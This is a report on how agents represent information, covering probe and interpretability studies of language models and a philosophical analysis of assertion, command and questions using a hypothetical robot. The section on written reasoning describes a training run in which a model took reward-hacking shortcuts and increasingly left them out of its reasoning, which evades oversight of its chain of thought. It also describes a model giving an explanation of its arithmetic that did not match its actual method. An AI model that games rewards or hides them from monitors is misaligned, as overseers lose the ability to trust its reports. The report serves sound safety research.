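In other agents, information about the best action has less influence. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate five-by-five grids while seeing only the four neighbouring squares at each step. A linear probe read which move would leave the shortest route to the goal, given what the model had seen so far. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of situations.

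The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so the probe may have done some of the calculation itself. But it also did well when an obstacle blocked the direct route to the goal. A linear probe would struggle to work out a detour from a map alone, so the models had probably done at least part of the calculation.

Pushing the activity along the probe's weights had only limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. The models may still use the information, because the best direction for reading a variable may differ from the direction in which the variable changes the activity. Suppose one unit holds v + n, where v is the value of a move and n is irrelevant noise, and another holds n alone. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), but when v rises by 1, the activity changes by (1, 0). A later part of the network that adds the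 two units would respond to this change but not to a push along (1, −1).

Luo and colleagues therefore measured how the models' internal activity changes naturally when the values of the available moves change, for example because a square is blocked instead of free. Pushing the activity in that direction influenced the models' preferences more consistently, particularly in later layers. When they used the probe to guide such pushes in a simulated online shop, one model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, so better choices were possible with information the model already had.

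### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and much of its training consists of predicting the next one, but looking ahead can still help it. A comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of a question whose answer is "An astronomer". The model cannot reliably choose "An" over "A" unless something in it already indicates that the next word will start with a vowel.

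Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found longer plans in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified replacement for parts of the network from "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the replacement to form hypotheses, then tested these by intervening on the original model. In one test, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

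These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. The intervention worked only at the line break, where the features were normally active. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. When the first line ended in "light", for example, injecting "green" made the model write about a green meadow and break the rhyme.

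The study found planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are cases where it worked. The poems therefore show that this model makes such plans, but not how much of its writing depends on them.

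### Words that a model disowns

A plan can also leave a record that the model uses later. Lindsey (2026) tested this in several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident.

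Next, Lindsey added a pattern of activity for the random word, such as "bread", while the model was reading the sentence. The model then more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the model's supposed answer. This suggests that the model was using its earlier activity to judge what it had intended.

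This need not involve much self-knowledge, because the model might only check whether the word fits everything it has processed so far, including the injected concept. The earlier activity still works as a record, because it affects a later answer. The injected concept also makes that answer wrong, since the model never planned to say "bread".

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the concept in about 20% of trials, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

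Later studies agree that models can detect injections but disagree somewhat about what the models detect. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when a model was playing the assistant role it had learned in later training. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detected that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the injected concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete things such as apples.

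That is a serious objection to treating a correct detection as a report of what the injected state is about. It is less damaging to the test with replaced words, where the effect depended on which concept Lindsey injected. Training can also improve reports of content. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly named one, a volcano, that this training had not included.

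### Written reasoning as an announcement

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text often seems to describe what the model is about to do, and developers can read it to catch unwanted behaviour. How much they can rely on it depends on how training has shaped the text.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

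Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, taking shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task as intended. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

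To see what this does to someone reading the reasoning, suppose that the model initially takes a shortcut on 20% of tasks and never mentions one that it hasn't taken. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the chance that there was one anyway is

(0.2 × 0.112) / (0.2 × 0.112 + 0.8) = 2.7%.

If shortcuts become 26% more common, the model takes them on 25.2% of tasks. If it leaves 36.4% of them unmentioned, the chance that it took a shortcut on a task where it mentions none is 10.9%, about four times what it was before.

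This is only one small run, but a comparison supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less often. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure does not seem to have made the model take fewer shortcuts.

The lamp robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has an indicator light that comes on before every left turn, and an engineer who wants fewer left turns penalises the light. If the light is wired directly to the plan bit, the robot can avoid the penalty only by planning fewer left turns. But if it has its own adjustable connection, the robot can learn to keep the light off and turn left as before. The light would then no longer predict the turn, although the plan bit still would, because the reward still depends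 on turning correctly.

Developers can also reward a model for being open about what influences it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt has influenced their answer, before any reinforcement learning that might reward them for exploiting such hints. This training encourages the acknowledgement whether or not the answer is right. Later training can still weaken the habit if it rewards leaving the acknowledgement out, as the pressure in Google's run seems to have done.

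## Telling an assertion from a command

When a language model writes that a hint influenced its answer, English grammar marks the sentence as a statement. The lamp robot's bits have no grammar, so something else would have to make one bit a statement and another an order. Nothing does this in the simplest version of the robot, where the memory bit controls the turn directly. The value the bit takes after a red lamp could equally well mean "the lamp was red" or "turn left."

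### Signals that do both jobs

David Lewis noticed this ambiguity when he introduced signalling games. He distinguished signals-that, which are like statements, from signals-to, which are like orders, and called a signal neutral if it fits both descriptions. Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain his distinction in terms of discretion. A signal is indicative, like a statement, if the sender passes on what it has seen and trusts the receiver to respond sensibly given everything else the receiver knows. The sender doesn't need to know what that response will be. A signal is imperative if the sender works out what should happen and the receiver just does it. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to take a pill has used her discretion. A friend who mentions that the road is icy leaves the decision to the driver. In the simplest lamp robot, neither the writer nor the reader has any discretion, so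 the memory bit is neutral.

Huttegger (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* that the philosopher William Harms thought simple signals start out with "primitive content", which comes from two conventions. One specifies the state of the world that makes the signal true, and the other specifies the proper response. Philosophers of language more often start with a proposition, such as that the door is open, and treat "open the door" as a way of using that proposition to command. Harms's account does not need propositions, which makes it easier to apply to a single bit.

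Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, used the name "pushmi-pullyu" for states that describe and direct at once. She argued that a purely descriptive state is useless unless combined with a representation of a goal, and a purely directive one unless combined with representations of facts. An animal must therefore be able to combine facts and goals before it can benefit from representing them separately.

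Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that theories like Millikan's imply that every representation is both a description and an order, which undermines one of the main reasons for introducing the pushmi-pullyu category. The problem could arise because, if a state's content depends on how its consumer uses it, there is always something the consumer is supposed to do with it. Separating descriptions from orders therefore requires looking at more than whether a state has a cause and a use.

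### Who has to deliberate

Huttegger turned Lewis's suggestion into a game in which the players choose whether to deliberate. He defines deliberation broadly, as any process that takes in information and eventually produces an output, so even a cell could do it. Deliberating takes time, but skipping it can lead to a bad decision.

Several animal signals seem to fit the distinction between assertions and commands. Vervet monkeys run up trees immediately when they hear the alarm call for a leopard, but stand up and look around when they hear the call for a snake. Huttegger suggests reading the leopard call as an imperative and the snake call as an indicative. California ground squirrels have one call mainly for birds of prey and another mainly for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the "wrong" call for a distant bird or a ground predator that is already close. The calls therefore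 seem to depend more on urgency than on the kind of predator. In a group of wild chimpanzees, the dominant male, Brutus, drummed on trees to indicate a change of direction or an hour's rest. It is much simpler to treat his drumming as an order than as a description.

Huttegger's game has two equally likely states. Both players earn 1 if everything in the relevant row is right, and 0 otherwise:

| | Sender | Receiver | Correct act |
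|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (for example, a predator is close) | Deliberates | Does not deliberate | Act 1 |
| State 2 (for example, a predator is far away) | Does not deliberate | Deliberates | Act 2 |

The sender chooses whether to deliberate and which signal to send in each state, which gives 16 strategies. The receiver also has 16. There are 54 equilibria in which neither player randomizes, but only two are strict, meaning that a player who switched strategy while the other didn't would do worse. In both, the players always earn 1, and the two differ only in which signal goes with which state. Huttegger counts the signal for state 1 as an imperative and the signal for state 2 as an indicative. His simulated populations always ended at one of these two equilibria, reaching each about equally often.

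In a less rigid version, the players still earn 1/2 if the wrong one deliberates but the act is correct. This game has six strict equilibria. The two best ones earn 1, and simulated populations reached each of them about 40% of the time. In the other four, one player deliberates in both states and the other never does. Each of these earns (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, and populations reached each about 5% of the time. By Lewis's criterion, both signals in such an equilibrium are of the same kind. If a correct act earns 1 no matter who deliberates, the division of labour no longer matters, and neither does the distinction between assertions and commands.

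*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) reports two objections. Kevin Zollman pointed out in 2011 that each signal in Huttegger's best equilibria carries full information about both the state and the act. He thought that an indicative should carry full information only about the state, and an imperative only about the act. Michael Franke objected that linguists do not identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. Chen notes that this objection is less relevant to animal signals. It is also less relevant to signals inside a robot.

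The game's payoffs specify in advance who should deliberate in each state. The game shows that a population can evolve a division of labour that suits these payoffs, but it does not explain where the need for that division comes from.

### One message for two wheels

Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers, who must do different things. The lamp robot's wheels can take the place of the receivers. To turn left, the robot runs its right wheel and stops its left one, and to turn right it does the opposite. The sender sees the lamp and sends a 0 or a 1 to each wheel. Two of the codes that earn every reward are:

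| | After red | After green | Effect of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared message | 1 to both wheels | 0 to both wheels | Right wheel runs, left wheel stops |
| Separate orders | 1 to the right wheel, 0 to the left | 0 to the right wheel, 1 to the left | Whichever wheel receives it runs |

With the shared message, a 1 always means that the lamp was red, but someone who doesn't know which wheel received it can't tell whether that wheel will run or stop. With separate orders, a 1 always makes a wheel run, but it is as likely to occur after a green lamp as after a red one. Zollman therefore counts the shared messages as assertions and the separate orders as directives.

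Chen objects that assertions and directives never occur together at these equilibria. Zollman's criterion has a further problem inside a robot. If an engineer swaps 0 and 1 at both ends of the wire to the left wheel, the shared message becomes a pair of separate orders, yet the robot behaves exactly as before. Nothing in the robot depends on whether a 1 on one wire is the same signal as a 1 on the other. Whichever code the robot uses, each wire considered separately carries 1 bit about the lamp and 1 bit about what its wheel will do. The criterion makes sense for a call that a troop of monkeys hears, because all the listeners receive the same signal, but it doesn't sort the signals on these two wires into assertions and commands.

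### A marker for orders

Many languages have special forms for imperatives, and English imperatives usually drop the subject. Franke (2012) argues in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that models should apply the criteria linguists use to distinguish kinds of clause across languages. He offers one model that separates assertions from imperatives by what they denote and another that does so by their effect on the conversation. The second requires norms to evolve along with meanings, because a directive gives the hearer something to comply with.

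Chen's game is about the marking itself. It is abstract, but we can apply it to the lamp robot by bringing back the tone that sounds after the lamp has gone dark. This time the tone matters only on some trials, and a second lamp shows in advance whether it will. The writer sees both lamps but doesn't hear the tone. The reader hears the tone but doesn't see the lamps. The writer sends the reader two bits, and all eight combinations of lamps and tone are equally likely:

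| Will the tone matter? | Main lamp | Correct turn after a high tone | Correct turn after a low tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Red | Left | Left |
| No | Green | Right | Right |
| Yes | Red | Left | Right |
| Yes | Green | Right | Left |

The writer can see four situations and has four possible messages. If each situation has its own message, the reader can always choose the correct turn. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the messages, and the robot earns every reward with any of them. In 8 of the 24, each bit tracks one lamp. There are two ways to pair the bits with the lamps and two codes for each bit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2. Chen calls the other 16 cross-cutting, because at least one bit doesn't track either lamp by itself. For example, a bit might be 1 when the main lamp is red and the tone won't matter, and also when the main lamp is green and the tone will matter.

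In the 8 separable codes, Chen interprets one bit as a marker of whether the tone will matter. If it won't, the message is enough to determine the turn, so Chen counts the message as an imperative. If it will, the reader learns the lamp's colour but has to listen before turning, so Chen counts the message as an indicative. The other bit is the same in both cases. Chen compares this to "the door is closed" and "close the door", which are both about the door being closed.

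Chen simulated the game with simple reinforcement learning. Of the runs that reached one of the 24 perfect codes, about a third reached a separable one. Eight of the 24 codes are separable, so we would expect this result if the parts of a message had no effect on learning. The simulations therefore show that a marker can emerge, but not that learning favours one. A reader with a separate urn for each complete message doesn't use the marker as a separate part, and neither does the standard receiver in Freeborn's test.

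Chen also considers the objection that the marker only reports another fact, which would make all the messages indicative. He accepts this as a legitimate interpretation and suggests extending the game so that the receiver must first decide whether to consult the additional information. If listening to the tone reduces the robot's payoff by 0.1, a robot that always listens averages 0.9, while one that listens only when the marker indicates that the tone matters averages 0.95. The marker would then control part of what the receiver does.

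A more serious difficulty is that the two kinds of message, unlike the sentences about the door, don't share content. People say "close the door" when the door is open, and the hearer complies by closing it. In Chen's game, the supposed imperative contains a bit for "red" only when the lamp has already been red, and turning left doesn't make it red. The message is more like a shout of "fire!" among people who all know that they should leave. Its content is one of Harms's state-act pairs, so the marker shows whether a signal determines the act, not whether it is a statement or a command.

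### What the tone does to the two bits

The two are easier to separate in the version of the robot that we used to test for plans, in which a low tone always reverses the correct turn. If high and low tones are equally common, its memory bit carries information only about the lamp, and its plan bit only about the turn. Suppose the memory bit is 1 after red. When it is 1, the robot will turn left if the tone is high and right if it is low. When the plan bit is "left", the lamp may have been red and the tone high, or the lamp green and the tone low.

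This meets Zollman's requirement with only one reader for each bit, and both kinds of signal occur in the same robot. It also meets Lewis's requirement, because the process that reads the memory bit has to take the tone into account, while the wheels respond only to the plan bit.

Steinert-Threlkeld, Schlenker and Chemla (2021) show more generally, in *Referential and general calls in primate semantics*, that if a signal does not determine an act, either the sender's signals leave out something the sender observed or the receiver knows something the sender did not. In the robot, the memory bit leaves out nothing the writer observed, but the reader hears the tone and the writer does not. The memory bit would therefore come to describe the lamp without prescribing a turn, even if no one had intended it to.

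Learning is harder with the tone, at least at first. Suppose we leave out the plan bit and give the reader a separate urn for each combination of memory bit and tone. After the first reward, the chance of success rises from 1/2 to 73/144, which is half the improvement the robot gets without the tone. The reader has to learn four responses instead of two, and each reward strengthens only one of them.

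The separation also comes in degrees. If the tone is low on a fraction q of trials, the memory bit's information about the turn is

1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

The plan bit's information about the lamp is the same.

| Share of trials with a low tone | Memory bit's information about the lamp | Memory bit's information about the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
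| 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

At 10%, one might call the memory bit mainly indicative. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, use a model in the tradition of Lewis and Skyrms to draw a similarly graded conclusion about signals inside an organism.

But these figures depend on how often the low tone sounds as well as on the robot. Suppose a robot learns with equally common tones and then moves to a room where the tone is always high. The memory bit now carries 1 bit about the turn as well as the lamp, so by Zollman's criterion it is no longer indicative. Yet the robot works as before, and a low tone would still reverse its turn. A better test is to fix the memory bit, change the tone and see whether the turn changes. If the plan bit is fixed instead, changing the tone should not change the turn. This tests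 directly for Lewis's discretion, and the result doesn't depend on how often each tone normally sounds.

A sceptic could still describe both bits the other way round. The memory bit's 1 could be the conditional order "turn left if the tone is high and right if it is low". The plan bit could be the statement "the reward is on the left", since it perfectly tracks where the reward is. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues exclude conditional orders by stipulating that only fairly simple actions count. That won't persuade the sceptic, but we have a better reason to prefer the simpler descriptions if the robot has several uses for the memory bit. Suppose it also learns to flash a light on request if the lamp was red, and to return to the lamp if it was green. The conditional order then needs a new clause for each use, whereas "the lamp was red" stays the same and explains why all these responses work.

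The redescription of the plan bit is harder to dismiss, since the plan bit does carry full information about where the reward is. But the wheels respond to it in only one way, and they receive nothing else that could make a different response appropriate. If another part of the robot used the plan bit to predict the reward, the bit's content could be directive for the wheels and descriptive for that other part, much as a general's written order is an instruction to the troops and useful information to a spy.

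### Assertions as orders

This report has so far treated signals as indicative if they leave open which act follows. Bertrand Russell thought that even ordinary statements are a kind of order. In 1940 he wrote that a mere statement should begin with "know that", because people assert what they want their hearers to know, and usually want them to act on that knowledge. Schiller's *Directing Thought* defends a modified version of this view, in which whatever makes a speech act an assertion also makes it a directive.

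Schiller assumes that a speaker's intentions determine what kind of speech act they perform. A directive is an attempt to get someone to do something for practical reasons, which concern their aims and not just what is true. Schiller follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in treating an assertion as an attempt to change the common ground, which is the information that participants jointly accept for the purposes of the conversation.

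Accepting something in this sense does not require believing it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the man is drinking mineral water, but he goes along with her description for the practical reason that correcting it would interrupt the conversation. If assertions generally aim at this kind of acceptance, they are attempts to get people to treat something as true for practical reasons, so they are directives.

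Bob does come to believe that the man is a philosopher, though, which is what Alice asserted. The martini was only a way of identifying him. Schiller's other examples support the argument better. In one, someone says "I'm quite hungry", and the listener doesn't believe them but makes them a sandwich anyway, curious about what they will do with it. The speaker gets what they wanted, so an assertion can succeed in one respect without producing belief. But many assertions still seem to aim at belief. If that aim is essential to assertion, as Paul Grice held, the argument fails, because beliefs should respond to evidence and not to convenience. Schiller accepts that people sometimes speak in order to be believed, as when they tell friends that they care about them, and that Stalnaker's account may cover only conversations that are joint inquiries.

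The argument doesn't transfer easily to the lamp robot, because the process that reads the memory bit can't privately doubt that the lamp was red while going along with it for practical reasons. Russell's simpler observation does apply, since training preserves the memory bit's code because of what the robot does with it. But even if we call the memory bit an order to treat the lamp as having been red, the robot could carry it out by turning either way, depending on the tone, whereas only a left turn carries out the plan bit's order. The two bits would still differ, but as two kinds of order. Schiller likewise allows that informing people differs from directing them.

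### Commitment

Another objection is that the memory bit cannot be an assertion because nobody is responsible for its truth. On accounts such as Robert Brandom's, a person who asserts something commits to its truth, so hearers may rely on the claim and hold the speaker responsible if it is false. Some accounts of commands similarly require the speaker to have authority over the hearer. The lamp robot has neither relationship. If its sensor fails and the memory bit is wrong, the robot may miss a reward, but whatever reads the bit cannot demand an explanation. Nor can the wheels refuse to turn, although they can jam.

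In *The cultural evolution of speech act norms*, Green (2025) sketches how asserting and commanding could have developed through cultural evolution. He argues that these practices benefit the communities that have them, and so are not arbitrary conventions. In *Assertion and convention*, he suggests that assertion belongs to practices that evolved to support the reliable transmission of information. On this view, the norms serve a purpose, so it makes sense to ask whether signals inside a robot need them.

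Holding speakers responsible for what they say is most useful where people's interests differ. A seller may gain by lying about a car, and buyers who expect this will stop listening. Planer and Godfrey-Smith review models in which signals lose their information as interests diverge, unless something penalizes dishonesty or makes it less rewarding. Holding speakers responsible is one way to penalize it. A computer search of hundreds of thousands of games with three states found that common interest strongly predicts whether informative signals can last, but in a few games they could last even though the sender and receiver ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state.

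The lamp robot's writer and reader share every reward, so they don't need the protection of a system of accountability. This explains why the robot's internal signals could be reliable without commitments, but it doesn't make them assertions. If an assertion is something a speaker makes and answers for, the memory bit is not an assertion, and for similar reasons the plan bit is not a command. The bits can still have descriptive and directive content, because that depends on how the robot uses them. Similarly, a map can be wrong about a road without asserting anything.

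An engineer could make the robot's internal signals more like assertions by having several writers send the reader their own bits about the lamp, and rewarding each writer separately when the robot turns in a direction that suits it. The reader would tally each writer's errors and give less weight to writers that are often wrong, much as people give less credence to someone who often says false things. But the reader would treat a writer with a faulty sensor the same as one that sent false bits to increase its reward, whereas people usually distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

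## Whether an agent can put questions to itself

A bit that sent the lamp robot back to check the lamp might count as a question, because it would neither record a colour nor determine a turn. To see what else such a bit would need, suppose the robot can press a button that briefly relights the lamp in the same colour. Each press carries a penalty, such as lost time or battery charge, and a correct turn still earns 1.

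### When another look pays

If the robot's memory is right with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, the robot earns p on average by turning without looking. If it looks and sees the colour clearly, it earns 1 minus the cost c. A look therefore gains it

1 − p − c.

A look is worth up to 0.5 when the agent's memory is no better than chance, but at most 0.1 when its memory is 90% reliable.

Suppose that each look reduces the reward by 0.2 and that on half of the trials a knock scrambles the memory bit, which is otherwise 90% reliable. A robot that never looks averages (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, and one that always looks averages 0.8. If the robot also has a search bit that comes on when a sensor detects a knock and makes the robot press the button to look, the average rises to (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. A robot that learns from reward could therefore learn to use the search bit this way.

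A look can also be informative and still worth nothing. Suppose that the relit lamp is so dim that the robot identifies its colour only 80% of the time. If a 90% reliable memory bit has its red value and the dim light looks green, the chance that the lamp was red is still

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Looking would give the robot about 0.1 bits of information about the lamp, but the robot should turn left whatever it sees. An agent that cares only about its next reward would not give up any reward to look, though a curious one might.

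### "Look" or "find out"

The search bit may just be an order to press the button, though on one account a question is also a kind of order. Kissine (2016), in *Non-Assertion Speech Acts*, explains that classic speech act theory treats a question as a request for the hearer to supply information. He objects that no language seems to use exactly the same type of sentence for questions and commands, and that people respond to a command by doing something but to a question by asserting something.

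The objection from grammar does not apply to the robot, because it has no grammar. The other objection points to a real difference between two possible uses of the search bit. It could be an order to press the button, which the robot fulfils by pressing it even if the bulb has burned out, or a request for information, which only a new record of the lamp's colour fulfils. The record can have either value but must match the lamp, so a robot that reset its memory bit by tossing a coin would not have complied. Like an order, the request calls for a change, but the result has to fit the world, as a statement does.

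An engineer could interfere with the search to find out which kind of order the search bit is:

| What happens while the search bit is on | If the bit means "press the button" | If the bit means "find out the colour" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot presses the button, but the bulb fails | The bit goes off | The bit stays on, and the robot tries another source |
| Before the robot presses, a buzzer sounds, and the robot knows which pitch goes with which colour | The robot presses anyway | The bit goes off, and the robot turns without pressing |

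The robot described so far would fail both tests, because its search bit only triggers the button. To pass, it would need a second source of information and a way to turn the search bit off once the memory bit is reliable again. Tekülve and Schöner's robot already ends an intention when a predicted result matches what it senses. A search for the lamp's colour would have to end on either of two results, without the robot predicting which. A wrong result would end it too, just as a person stops looking for their keys once they falsely believe they left them at work.

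The result that ends a search also helps show which question the agent has. Semantic theories often treat a question as a set of possible answers. Suppose the lamp has three equally likely colours, each with its own correct turn. "Was it red?" has two possible answers, and a robot that learns the right one turns correctly with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. "Which colour was it?" has three possible answers, and a robot that learns the right one always turns correctly. A robot that stops searching when it learns that the lamp was not red has the first question, while one that continues until a single colour is left has the second.

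### Attitudes towards questions

Some philosophers think that curiosity and wondering are a distinct kind of attitude whose content is a question, whereas the content of a belief is a proposition. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, apply this idea to animals. A bird that has hidden food may search its memory for the place and find nothing. This failure causes an emotion-like state with the content "where food is". The state makes the bird start foraging and normally keeps motivating it until it forms a belief that answers the question, such as "the food is under that log".

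On a common alternative view, a curious animal wants to know something. Carruthers and Williams object that wanting to know requires the animal to think about knowledge, and so about its own mind, whereas "where food is" concerns only food. Ignorance triggers the search, but the animal doesn't have to represent its ignorance.

The search bit resembles a plan more than an emotion. In *Intentions and Inquiry*, Daniel Friedman (2024) argues that inquiry requires an intention to answer a question but does not require curiosity. A bored scientist who works on an assigned problem is inquiring into it. Someone who daydreams about subatomic particles without planning to learn about them is not inquiring in any serious sense. An inquiry ends when the inquirer settles on an answer, for example by coming to believe it.

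He also discusses Morse, a detective who pretends to investigate a murder he committed. Morse does what an investigator would do until the evidence begins to point to him, and then he hides it. A robot rewarded for every press of the button would be similar. It would press after a knock, like the robot with the search bit, but it would keep pressing after it had seen the colour.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that curiosity doesn't require a question. Instead, a signal of ignorance produces an urge to approach, sniff or look. Learning is rewarding, and it weakens the signal, so the urge fades. One argument for the theory is that curiosity often fades gradually. A young rat in a new maze explores less and less as it learns the layout, but if its question were "what is around here?", the first corner it found would be a complete answer. Another argument is that animals weigh curiosity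 against fear and hunger, and it is easier to see how an animal could attach a value to looking than to a question. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, saying that the rat implicitly asks what is around it explains nothing further.

The engineer's two tests can't settle this dispute, because an urge driven by ignorance would also outlast a failed bulb and fade after the buzzer. A question, unlike a general urge, specifies what is missing. Suppose the robot has missed both the lamp and the tone. A single ignorance signal might send it through all its usual routines until the signal faded. If it had a separate state for each missing fact, it could combine "what colour was the lamp?" with the newly learned fact that another robot saw the lamp, for example, and go straight to that robot. Carruthers and Williams do think curiosity can lead to planning as well as automatic actions.

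They also cite experiments on how infants explored surprising objects. Infants tended to bang a toy on a surface after seeing it apparently pass through a solid wall, and to drop it after seeing it apparently hang in the air. A general signal of ignorance would not explain this difference by itself, though a defender of the motoric theory could reply that each surprise activates its own set of actions.

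How much of the dispute remains depends on what a question requires. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects to explicit questions built from concepts such as WHAT and WHERE. Accounts like Millikan's and Shea's don't require such concepts. If the memory bit can be about the lamp without containing a symbol for "lamp", a search state could be about which colour the lamp was without containing a symbol for "which".

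### Asking another person, the world or oneself

People also ask questions aloud. In *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, Habgood-Coote (2025) argues that they are then always proposing to someone else a shared intention to answer the question. This view replaces the usual idea that people who ask a question express their curiosity and direct the hearer to satisfy it. A teacher who asks for the capital of Mali already knows it, and proposes that the hearer answer. In 1852 Frederick Douglass asked an audience what the Fourth of July meant to the American slave, proposing to answer the question himself, and then did so. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented his colleagues with problems that nobody had solved, proposing that everyone work together to answer them.

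A lamp robot on its own has nobody to make such a proposal to. Its writer and reader don't qualify as the two parties because, as with assertions and commands, neither can refuse the other or hold it responsible. By this standard, the robot cannot ask anything. But Habgood-Coote is describing a speech act, which he separates from attitudes such as curiosity. The teacher can ask without being curious, so an agent may also be able to have a question without asking it.

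Jane Friedman (2026), in a draft called *The Interrogative Structure of Inquiry*, uses "asking" more broadly. Suppose you put on your gloves and walk to a library to find out whether it has a certain book. Once there, you might search the shelves or ask the librarian. Friedman counts both as asking, because each is a way to draw a particular piece of information from a source. Putting on your gloves was part of the effort, but it doesn't count because it was not a way of investigating whether the book was there. When you search the shelves you put the question to the world, and when you ask the librarian you put it to a person. You can also put questions to yourself, by searching your memory or by reasoning.

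On this view, a robot with the right kind of search state asks the world about the lamp when it presses the button. It could even ask itself, by checking another trace of the lamp, such as the warmth of its casing if it had a heat sensor.

Using the word this broadly may seem to turn all perception into questioning. The philosopher John Holbo raises this worry about the idea of questioning nature in a blog post on animals and questions. He argues that an animal that opens its eyes gathers information without asking for it. Friedman's account can exclude such cases, because she requires the agent to direct its search at a question. For example, someone on a bench who decides to count passing orange cars has to look for them. The lamp robot's look at the start of each trial would not count as questioning, since it happens whatever state the robot is in, but the look that the search bit triggers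 might.

Friedman also separates getting an answer from inquiring successfully. Someone might wonder who is coming to dinner but make little effort to find out. If they then slip on a piece of paper that turns out to be the guest list, they have their answer, but their inquiry did not produce it. Similarly, an unexpected buzzer could end the robot's search without making it successful.

### Animals that look before they choose

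Monkeys and apes often search for information they need. Carruthers and Williams describe experiments in which an animal knows that food is in one of two places but has not seen which. Macaques and apes look before they choose, whereas capuchin monkeys tend not to.

Capuchins may just be less cautious. In a related task, a monkey has to make a difficult choice, such as which of two lines is longer. A correct choice earns food, a wrong one brings a delay, and the monkey can skip the trial. Macaques skip more trials as the task gets harder. Capuchins did not use the option sensibly at first, but they began to when they had to choose among six items, which cut the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to less than 20%. An alternative to guessing is more useful when a guess is less likely to succeed, as with the lamp robot. An animal may therefore be able to look first but not do so when a guess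 is likely enough to succeed.

Many psychologists infer from such experiments that monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues gave people a similar skipping task and also asked them to rate their confidence in their answers. People's performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as other adults on the skipping task but were worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that skipping requires estimating the risk of a bad outcome but not thinking about one's own mind. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) defends the intermediate position that agents can monitor their own search for information without representing their mental states as mental states. A bit that turns on when the lamp robot's memory is unreliable would be a very simple example of such monitoring.

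Animals also give up rewards for information they can't use. Monkeys and pigeons often prefer an option that signals early whether food is coming, even though the signal doesn't affect whether it comes. In one study, pigeons preferred such an option with food on 50% of trials to an option with food on 75%, so they gave up a third of the food. The lamp robot's formula can't explain this, because nothing the pigeon learns could improve its next choice.

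The pigeons may simply like good news, rather than want to know whether food is coming. In another study, Fortes and colleagues (2016) found that pigeons disregard bad news. If the birds wanted the information, the signal for no food should attract them as much as the signal for food, because the two are equally informative.

### Apes that answer but may not ask

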